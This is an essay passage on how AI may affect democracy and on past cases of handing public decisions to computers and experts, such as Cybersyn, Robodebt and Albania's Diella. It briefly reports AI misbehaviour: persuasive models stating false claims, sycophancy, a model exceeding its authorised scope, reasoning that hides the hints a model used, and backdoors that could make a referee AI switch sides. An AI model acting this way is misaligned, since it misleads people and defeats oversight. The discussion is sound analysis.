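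As early as 2003, Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas examined eight authoritarian countries in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* and concluded that the internet did not necessarily threaten their governments, several of which were using it for their own purposes. Forecasters could have reached the same conclusion by asking how rulers would respond to the internet.

The optimists were right that the internet can damage governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of how mobile internet spread between 2008 and 2017. People became less likely to approve of their government as coverage improved, but only where the government did not censor the internet. Among those countries, the effect was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television.

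Mobile internet may have reached regions that were already changing in other ways. To account for this, the economists used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks. They also found that after real corruption scandals, people with good coverage became more likely to see their government as corrupt, so some of the loss of trust was justified.

As mobile internet spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not. The autocrats Clinton had in mind could protect themselves through censorship. Democratic governments mostly left the internet free and so lacked this protection, which means the technology may have caused them more trouble than it caused China's rulers.

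Forecasters who are gloomy about AI repeat the error of 2000 in the other direction if they assume that rulers will use AI cleverly while voters, courts and rival politicians do nothing.

### A machine that can win an argument

People can question an AI system and argue with it, which they could not do with a pamphlet or a radio. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) considers how this might affect what citizens know and believe. Even a slight political bias could matter in a system that tens of millions of people consult. When researchers made language models choose between fixed answers, the models often leaned towards progressive and libertarian ones, but their replies in ordinary conversation were much more balanced. They also tended to agree with whoever was talking to them. But AI could also check facts, explain policies or help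 people with opposing views find common ground.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes an earlier view of AI persuasion out of date. Summerfield and colleagues had thought that AI's biggest effect on persuasion at the time was to make messages of roughly human quality very cheap to produce. In the 2026 study, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

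| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters did not improve significantly after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation.

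Those claims could persuade people even when they were false. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate ones, and people were very poor at noticing when the other side had made something up.

AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, as had the effect on donations. Conversations in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than the same conversations a year earlier.

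The experiment is weaker evidence of how many votes AI could change. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale is not the same as 13% of the vote, and few voters will spend 15 minutes debating policy with a stranger unless someone pays them. Radio changed the Nazi vote by only three or four points, but across a whole country. To have a similar effect, AI would need to reach people who have not volunteered to talk about politics, which could happen if they already use it every day for other things.

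### What would elites do with cheap persuasion?

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models an elite that can change public opinion at a cost. The elite needs a majority for any policy and does not know which policy it will want next year. Surprisingly, such an elite may try to divide voters who already agree with it.

An elite can save money by weakening support for its own policy. Suppose that shifting opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*², and that getting its way is worth 1,000 to the elite. Its current policy has 70% support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. If it waits, a reversal will mean shifting opinion by 20 points at a cost of 400, so the expected cost is 200. If it spends 49 now to lower support to 63%, a reversal will cost only 169, and the expected total is about 134.

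Very broad agreement is safe from the elite as long as persuasion is expensive. With 95% support, the cheapest way to prepare for a reversal has an expected cost of 675 and an expected benefit of 500, so the elite doesn't try to shift opinion. If AI made persuasion ten times cheaper, the expected cost would fall to 67.5 and the elite would try.

Two rival elites that take turns in power might behave differently. The next government can easily win over evenly divided voters, so each side also has a reason to build a majority that is too hard for its opponent to overturn. Kunievsky finds that, with two such elites, easier persuasion could make voters either more divided or more united.

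This is theory rather than evidence, and polarisation in the model means only an even split, with no hostility between the two halves. The model also assumes that opinions stay changed once the elite has shifted them. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that most of the change fades within months, so shifting opinion a year ahead would be less useful. An elite with cheap AI could still persuade people continually.

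Cheap persuasion could also change elites' choice between democracy and repression. In the earlier example of full automation, elites kept 95 of their 100 under repression, while voters would have taken 60 under democracy. If elites could persuade voters to settle for 3, they would keep 97 under democracy, minus the cost of persuasion. Elections might then survive because elites would lose little by allowing them.

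### Who controls the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and governments could get better systems than their opponents. Even if everyone had the same systems, the companies that make them would still decide which positions the systems will produce arguments for. Cheap AI might also spread power, by giving a small charity or local campaign the kind of skilled advocacy that only large organisations can afford now.

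The people who control an AI system can change its message as abruptly as those who controlled German radio did. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the answers were so strange, but they might well have missed a slight tilt on tax or immigration. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

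Democracies are better placed than Germany was in 1933, because several AI companies compete and people can run some models on their own computers. Dittmar and Seabold's work on printers suggests that competition makes it harder for authorities to block an idea. But the printers of 1517 competed to sell pamphlets and were under no pressure to present the Pope's side fairly. If people cannot tell when an AI is wrong, competing companies may have little reason to make theirs more accurate. Competition could stop any one group from dominating what voters hear and still leave many of them misinformed.

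Who controls the medium will therefore probably matter again, but giving control to an elected government would carry its own risk. The ministers who centralised German radio in 1932 controlled it for only a few months before it passed to Hitler.

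## Earlier cases of giving public decisions to experts, rules and computers

Unlike the ministers who lost German radio to Hitler, some governments give up control deliberately because they expect an expert, a formula or a machine to decide better than they would. Planners in the Soviet Union and Chile turned to computers, many democracies handed interest rates to central bankers, Australia let software decide who owed the government money, and Albania announced an AI minister. These cases differ in how much control the government actually gave up and how easily anyone could take it back.

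### Planning an economy by computer

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owned every factory and mine, nobody would trade machines or raw materials, so these would have no market prices. Without those prices, planners could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel that went into it. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up.

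Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never reaches a statistical office. For example, a shipping agent knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. Prices pass on the part of this knowledge that other people need. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

Lange thought computers had settled the argument. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that a computer could now solve his equations in less than a second.

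The most ambitious attempt to act on this idea was OGAS, a Soviet computer network that Viktor Glushkov, who ran an institute of cybernetics in Kiev, spent much of the 1960s designing. It would have linked a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would have seen what factories were doing almost as it happened, without waiting for reports to pass through the ministries. Glushkov estimated that the network would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and bring in at least five times as much.

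The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. The media historian Benjamin Peters describes the meeting in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, said computers were already useful in hen houses, where they controlled the lights and music to make the hens lay more eggs. Peters thinks Garbuzov's real worry was that a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, would run the network. The Politburo allowed ministries to computerise but did not approve the national system. The ministries then built many separate systems that often could not exchange data.

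Ministries had power partly because only they knew what their factories could do. Factory managers also did not want Moscow to see more, because they hid spare capacity to get easier targets. Planners could not run the economy without both groups, which gave both the kind of leverage that scarce workers have. Nobody built OGAS, so we cannot tell how well it would have worked.

Chile did build a system, Cybersyn, though it was much smaller. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run the companies that Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising. Factories sent daily figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. Beer wanted factories to keep their independence, so a factory received any warning first and had time to fix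 the problem before the next level of management was told.

By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised companies were taking part to some degree, according to the historian Eden Medina, but many of the figures arrived too late to be useful. Beer had hoped that workers would help to model their own factories, but the engineers mostly talked to managers.

The system's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and tens of thousands of trucks stopped running. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where goods were short and which trucks they could still use, sending around 2,000 messages a day. This kept some food and fuel moving, though the telex machines helped far more than the computer. But the strike ended only in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. The network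 reduced the truck owners' leverage, and it could also have reduced the leverage of strikers with a better cause.

Managers could ignore Cybersyn's warnings, and the government could have switched the system off without much disruption, as the officers who overthrew Allende in September 1973 did.

### Would AI solve the planners' problem?

Like Harari, von Knebel thinks AI could ease autocracies' old difficulty in processing information. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI can turn local staff's know-how into data that headquarters can use, which would weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. How much it would weaken that case depends on which part of the planners' problem we consider.

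Computing power is probably the easiest part of planning an economy by computer. In a 2012 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explained that, with standard methods, the calculation needed to find the best plan grows roughly as the number of goods raised to the power 3.5. Ten times as many goods therefore require about 3,000 times as much calculation, and by one estimate the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products. But computers are far faster than they were in 1970, and a government could settle for a good plan instead of the best one.

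Getting honest figures from managers is harder. Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a year, and planners set each target 5% above the previous year's output. A manager who makes 100 this year will miss next year's target of 105 and lose his bonus, so he makes 90 and says that is his limit. A faster computer would still use the false figure. AI could catch many such lies by comparing the factory's electricity use and deliveries with those of similar plants. It would be less able to estimate what the factory could make if its manager had a reason to try, and managers would learn which measurements to manipulate.

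Planners also need to know what people want, and people often don't know what they would give up for something until they face its price. AI can predict purchases well because it learns from billions of market choices, and a planner who abolished markets would lose that data. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski point out that giant retailers already plan internally on the scale of some countries, which is a fair objection to the claim that planning on such a scale is impossible. But these companies buy and sell at prices that other people influence, and they lose money when they plan badly.

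Hayek's objection would be much weaker under full automation. If AI systems ran the factories, they would have the local knowledge and no bonus to gain by misreporting it. They might still distort their reports if their developers had trained them to meet targets. Even with perfect information, someone would have to decide how much hospitals and housing are each worth before any calculation could choose between more of one and more of the other.

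AI would therefore probably make central planning less wasteful than it was in the Soviet Union, but not necessarily better than a market, since private companies would have AI too.

### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Central bank independence is the most successful example of democracies delegating a decision. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out a general theory of why a government might want to limit its own power, and inflation is one case of it. A government can create jobs for a while by letting inflation rise above what people expected when they agreed their wages. But people learn to expect higher inflation, and then it no longer creates extra jobs.

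With invented numbers, suppose a government gains 4 for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations, and inflation itself costs the square of its rate. The government's payoff is then

4 × (*π* − *π*ᵉ) − *π*²

where *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is what people expected. If they expect none, the government does best by choosing 2%, and gains 4. Once they expect 2%, the same inflation brings no extra jobs and costs 4. Going back to zero would now be worse, because inflation below expectations causes a slump and the payoff falls to −8. If the government could have committed itself to zero from the start, it would have lost nothing. Handing interest rates to officials who dislike inflation and do not face elections is a way to make that commitment.

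Governments had other motives too. When Britain's Labour Party won power in 1997, it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days, partly to reassure investors. In Chile, General Pinochet's dictatorship made the central bank independent in 1989, shortly before an elected government took over. The political scientist Delia Boylan sees this as an attempt to limit what the new government could do. Making a central bank independent can stop politicians from giving in to temptation at voters' expense, but it can also make it harder for voters to change an outgoing regime's policies.

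In a 1993 study, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared central bank independence and economic performance in sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones. Countries with more independent central banks did not appear to have slower growth or higher unemployment.

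Data from sixteen countries are not enough to show that central bank independence caused low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices whatever the law required. Adam Posen argued that both the independence and the low inflation resulted from the influence of powerful banks and investors who disliked inflation. In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found no general effect in a study of more than 100 countries. But Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez later found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in developing countries.

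In 2008, Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues offered a way to reconcile such results, finding that reforms worked best where politicians were moderately constrained. Rulers ignored the new law where courts and legislatures were weak, and policy was already fairly good where these institutions were strong. Turkey's central bank is legally independent, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors in less than two years and pressed for low interest rates. Official inflation reached 85% in October 2022. Inflation was also high that year in other places with independent central banks, peaking at around 11% in Britain and the euro area before their central banks brought it down.

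Central banks differ in who can take back the power they were given. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and Parliament can change the law with an ordinary vote. The Treasury can also overrule the Bank of England in an emergency if Parliament approves. Changing the European Central Bank's mandate would require every member state to agree to amend a treaty. When the ECB raised interest rates in 2011, which many economists now regard as a mistake, Spanish and Greek voters had no practical way to object.

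### Robodebt

Australia's government gave a computer a much simpler task. Between 2015 and 2019, its welfare agency compared the income people reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. But the law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

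Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. These rules are simpler than the real ones, but the error is the same.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while unemployed | A$0 | A$1,000 |
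| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Officials had used averaging before, but they usually checked the result, for instance by asking an employer. Under the new scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, people had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of discrepancy letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

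The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Two mothers told a Royal Commission, an official public inquiry, that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

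The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and blamed ministers and officials. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without a change to legislation, but ministers approved the scheme on the basis that no change was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed it and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also found that senior officials had failed to act on warnings and misled the ombudsman who investigated complaints.

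Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Rulings at that level were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. The department dropped averaging only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. Robodebt's software only did arithmetic, although the scheme is sometimes called an AI scandal. A more capable system might have noticed that the incomes were uneven, but people in the department already knew that.

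### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He promised that decisions on government contracts would leave the ministries and be "passed into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Rama has called Albania a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. Corruption in government contracts is a serious problem there, and the country has to reduce corruption to join the European Union.

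He has also described a much smaller role. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him as saying that the government delegates only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. DESIblitz reports that officials intend the system to help them draft contract terms, set conditions for bidders, fix a maximum price and check documents, with a person signing off each stage.

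Even this had apparently not begun a year later. In September 2026 the head of the public procurement agency told Balkan reporters that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. In practice it helps people use the government's online services, as it did when it was launched as a chatbot in January 2025. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents, but the figures come from the avatar's own promotional video.

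Diella is not legally a minister either. The presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", and 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out that wording. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and gave its reasons in November. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises them. The judges described Diella as a platform without legal personality and found nothing in the decrees to show that it had joined the Council of Ministers. They held that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided the merits and that only a human being can be a minister.

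As ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains, the majority found that it could not hear the case on the grounds the opposition had chosen. It did not rule that the appointment was constitutional, but it did set out conditions for using AI in government. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), these include a clear basis in law, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

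Tampering is a realistic worry because the people who choose an AI system's data and instructions can have relatives to favour, even though the system has none. Prosecutors have accused the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging contracts for a criminal group in return for bribes, and have frozen more than €40 million of assets. The charges remain unproven. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's own development was not among the contracts in question, and there is no sign that anyone used the platform to commit a crime.

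The government is nevertheless expanding its plans. In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his assurance that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This would be a safeguard if the pages included the reasons a bid lost.

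Candidates who promised to let AI guide their decisions have won few votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman who promised to follow a chatbot called AI Steve won 179 votes. The same year, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who planned to let a chatbot make the decisions won 327. In both cases the law required a human candidate. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes such failures as probably inevitable but Diella as different, because its intended job is to help choose who gets public money, not to propose policies. Companies can't ignore a system that scores their bids as easily as voters can ignore a candidate's chatbot.

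### What made a bad decision hard to undo

A legal power to take decisions back did not prevent harm. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt by instructing their department to stop it, yet it ran for more than four years. Governments deliberately made central bank independence harder to reverse, and it has done much less damage than Robodebt.

One reason is that a central bank's mistakes are hard to hide. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and everyone pays the higher prices. Robodebt's mistakes were spread across separate letters to people who could not see how the software had calculated the debt, and many assumed the error was their own. Outsiders can also judge a central bank against its target. The welfare agency's targets were for savings, so a false debt could look like a success until someone challenged it.

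What happened when nobody intervened also mattered. A Cybersyn warning had no effect until a manager acted on it, whereas a Robodebt notice became a debt unless its recipient disproved it. Albania's plan to have officials sign off each stage resembles Cybersyn on paper, but it could become more like Robodebt if officials approve hundreds of recommendations a day and have to justify only the ones they reject.

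The people affected also differed in how much power they had. Soviet ministries could block OGAS because planners needed their cooperation. The Australians who received debt notices were mostly poor and had nothing the government needed, so they depended on legal aid lawyers, journalists and, eventually, a court. Under full automation, far more people might be in the same position as those Australians.

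## Arguments for and against letting AI systems govern

Robodebt's software applied a rule that ministers had chosen, whereas Albania's prime minister talked of letting a machine make decisions on contracts. An argument for the first arrangement may not support the second, so it helps to separate four roles an AI system could have in government.

| Role | What the AI does | What people still do |
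|---|---|---|
| Advising | Forecasts results and recommends an option | Decide |
| Carrying out rules | Applies a law to particular cases | Make the law and hear appeals |
| Writing rules | Designs laws or policies to reach a goal | Choose the goal, and accept or reject the result |
| Having the final say | Decides, and nobody can overrule it | Live with the decision |

Public authorities already use AI in the first two roles. According to *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, AI helps them manage applications, predict risks, identify possible penalties and tell people the outcome.

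A system can move from advising to deciding without any change in the law. In Poland, software recommended how job centres should divide their help among unemployed people, and clerks had to review its recommendations. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that the clerks questioned fewer than 1 in 100. They may have thought the rest were right, but busy people also tend to accept whatever the screen already shows. Officially, the software only gave advice, but in practice it made nearly all the decisions. Poland dropped it in 2019, after the constitutional court objected to its legal basis.

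### A technocracy of machines

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a "magical decision box" that works out better policies than people can. His argument has three steps.

1. A society should judge policies by its basic values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should adopt the policies that serve those values best.
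3. AI can identify these policies better than people can.

The third step is an assumption, and Sætra did not claim that AI in 2020 met it. He would let AI write rules while people kept control of society's direction.

Sætra considers five objections. People may need to take part in politics to live well, and a government may lose its legitimacy if they don't. Machines are not moral beings, so perhaps they should not decide matters that affect people's lives. Their reasoning may be impossible to follow, and there may be nobody accountable for the results. Sætra concludes that none of these objections defeats the proposal, provided that people set the goals and the system has adequate controls and backups. He thinks it could even revive democracy by giving citizens a reason to argue about what kind of society they want. But the University of Oslo reports his view that, if human involvement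 in politics matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences for it.

The controls are harder to provide than the argument suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A governing AI with that fault would fail Sætra's conditions, however good its policies were.

### Better predictions

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented most of the harm from COVID-19. In his example, a local official in Wuhan with reason to play down the first cases could have avoided blame by following an adviser that his superiors trusted. In the United States, the public health agency blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test failed. An adviser could have told the president that this delay would lose him votes. Years earlier,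 advisers could have shown that preventing pandemics was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

The pandemic is an awkward example because experts already knew much of this, and Shulman himself notes that they had warned about coronaviruses. Robodebt also went ahead despite a legal warning. Politicians who ignore good advice from people may also ignore it from AI systems.

Shulman replies that everyone could consult the same adviser, so a politician who went against it would look much worse when things went wrong. He thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters changed sides for that reason. This is a good argument for publishing AI advice. Ministers could easily dismiss the legal advice on Robodebt because the public had not seen it.

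Better prediction can also justify letting AI carry out a rule that calls for a forecast. New York judges, for example, have to estimate whether a defendant will come back to court if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to a quarter without jailing more people. Their estimate came from a simulation, and the judges may have had good reasons for some decisions that were not recorded in the data.

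AI could help write rules by testing thousands of possible taxes on a simulated economy. Sætra mentions an experimental "AI Economist" intended to both raise productivity and reduce inequality. But when those two aims conflict, no forecast can determine how much of one to give up for the other, so accuracy alone is a poor argument for giving AI the final say.

### Bribes, fatigue and the next election

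An AI system has no relatives to favour and does not get tired. These advantages matter most when officials apply rules to thousands of similar cases. In a 2011 study, Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session, so fatigue may explain much less of the pattern than it seems to.

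People can still bribe whoever chooses the system's data and instructions, as the Diella case suggests. One bribe could affect every contract in the country, whereas a corrupt clerk can usually rig only a few. The best reply is that machines are easier to test. An auditor can change the name on a bid, run the system again and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a human official.

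Testing would also help check whether a system treats people equally. Algorithms often reproduce the biases of the people who made earlier decisions, but Sætra argues that to judge them fairly, we should compare them with officials as they are. That seems right, though equal treatment is not enough, because a system can apply the same wrong formula to everyone, as Robodebt did.

Neither argument gives much support for using AI in the other roles. An adviser's freedom from bribery is useful only if the person it advises is honest. A system that writes the rules would attract lobbyists hoping to influence its goals, and an incorruptible ruler could still have bad aims.

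AI also doesn't have to win the next election, so it might plan further ahead than politicians do. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects the opposite. If AI systems choose which problems officials notice, and their developers have designed them to hold people's attention, they will favour dramatic crises over slow dangers. How far ahead an AI plans therefore depends on what its developers train it to do. An AI adviser that plans far ahead could still be valuable, for example in preventing pandemics, but an AI ruler that does so is riskier, because it would have to assume what people will want in fifty years.

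### A referee between rivals

Another argument concerns promises between states. Suppose two states, A and B, both claim territory worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. Each has an even chance of winning today, but next year AI will give A a 90% chance.

B can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war now but only 10 − 10 = 0 from a war later, so if B waits, A will be able to take nearly everything by threatening one. A would promise B 45 permanently, since that leaves A with 55 instead of the 40 it could expect from a war today. But B knows that A will soon be strong enough to break the promise, so B attacks.

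While interviewing the computer scientist David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours in 2025, Rob Wiblin suggested that the rivals could build an AI that all of them could inspect, to confirm that it would enforce the agreement. Central banks do something similar for promises of low inflation. This is the only argument for letting AI govern that clearly requires giving AI the final say, because an AI that could only advise A to keep its word would not reassure B.

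Shulman thinks such verification would be fairly easy once knowledge of how to build advanced AI is widespread, because each side could train and check its own systems. It would be harder earlier, when one country is well ahead. That country would not want to hand over the model that gives it bargaining power, and its rival might not know how to inspect the model. An inspector could also miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the system change sides, just as Shulman observes that Russia and China cannot find every flaw in Windows.

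In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. This requires no trust in a shared AI referee, but an attack on a data centre could start the war that a referee is supposed to prevent. AI referees may work eventually, but probably not in time for the shift in power that makes B want to attack.

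### Reasons that people can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that a government is legitimate only if people can understand how it makes decisions and take part in making them, however good its results. He called rule by algorithms "algocracy" and feared that it would prevent people from doing either. He considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, for instance by making algorithms easier to follow or improving people's abilities, but doubted that either approach would fully solve the problem.

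Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari apply a related test to officials and judges in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022). Their test requires a decision to serve the aims of the elected lawmakers, rest on reasons that fit those aims, and make those reasons accessible to the public. Machine learning finds statistical patterns, which may not be the kind of reasons the test requires. For instance, a model might reject a building permit because similar applications usually fail, when the legal question is whether this building is safe.

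Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be what produced the answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave one of the company's models hints, and its written reasoning mentioned them in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used them. The best reply to this objection is that judges have hidden motives too. An appeal court mostly asks whether the published reasons justify the decision, and it could ask the same about a decision by AI. Beckman and colleagues accept that some uses of AI could be legitimate if institutions ensure that people get proper reasons.

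This reply works when an AI carries out rules, as long as an independent person hears appeals. An AI that gives advice is less of a problem, since an official can reject advice that comes without a convincing reason. The objection is also weaker when an AI writes rules, because everyone can read a law whoever drafted it. If an AI has the final say, however, nobody can insist on better reasons.

### Who sets the goals

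Sætra's proposal depends on people choosing the ends and AI choosing the means. Suppose voters want fewer road deaths and quick journeys. One plan would save 100 lives a year and add five minutes to the average trip, and another would save 60 and add one minute. Both plans serve the voters' goals, so whoever decides how much extra travel time to accept for each life saved is choosing the policy. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too, but it is hard to see how voters could settle every such trade-off in advance.

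The system could instead show people the trade-offs and let them choose. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach to health spending in Thailand. Its system keeps competing values separate, instead of combining them into one score, so that people can weigh them. The paper adds that better technical performance does not by itself make an algorithm's decisions legitimate. This is a good answer, but it works by having AI go back to advising people instead of writing the rules.

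AI advice can also serve hidden goals. Shulman gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that suits OpenAI. He recommends that rival parties help train and audit the systems they rely on.

### The same mistake everywhere

If 101 officials judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority will be right about 98% of the time, because most of their mistakes cancel out. If 101 copies of a model are each right 95% of the time but all make the same mistakes, their majority is still right only 95% of the time. A country could therefore replace every official with a copy of a more accurate model and get worse decisions overall. Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2021, showing that employers can make worse hiring choices as a group if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than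 any one employer's judgement.

People's mistakes are not independent either, since officials go to the same universities and read the same newspapers. A government could also use models from several developers, and once it finds a fault in a model it can correct every copy at once. These replies are fairly convincing when AI systems only carry out rules, because appeals reveal faults. They are less convincing when a system has the final say, because it might make one disastrous decision before anyone noticed the fault.

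Shared errors also complicate one of Shulman's proposals. He suggests that the political left and right could each train an AI to predict events accurately, and that the public could trust answers the two agree on, just as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. But scientists can examine different fossils, while two models trained on much the same text might agree because they picked up the same error. Shulman would test the systems' methods on questions with known answers, which should catch many of these errors, though perhaps fewer on political questions that events never settle.

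### Lost skills and decisions that nobody can reverse

People who stop making decisions may forget how to make them. Sahoo predicts that human institutions would lose the ability to challenge AI within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These figures come from his simulation and depend on the values he chose for it, so they are a weak guide to real institutions.

Medicine offers better evidence that relying on AI can erode people's skills. In a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study compared different patients at different times, so other factors may have contributed to the drop. Governing also involves skills that have little in common with spotting growths, such as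 bargaining with opponents.

Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for people, even when AI would decide faster, to keep them in practice. This would be inefficient in the short run, but airlines accept a similar inefficiency when they make pilots practise flying by hand. Sætra's hope that people would spend more time debating values is another possible answer, but it seems optimistic. Citizens who never deal with the details may struggle to tell whether the AI's decisions reflect the values they chose.

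Lost skills also make delegation harder to reverse. Poland could abandon its software because job centres still had clerks who knew the work. A government that had dismissed such clerks would have to rebuild the office first. Governments could reduce this risk by giving each system an expiry date and keeping enough trained staff to replace it.

Security creates a more difficult conflict. Shulman argues that AI soldiers would have to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He would require something like a supermajority to change their rules, but a requirement that stops a usurper can also stop a narrow majority of voters from correcting a mistake.

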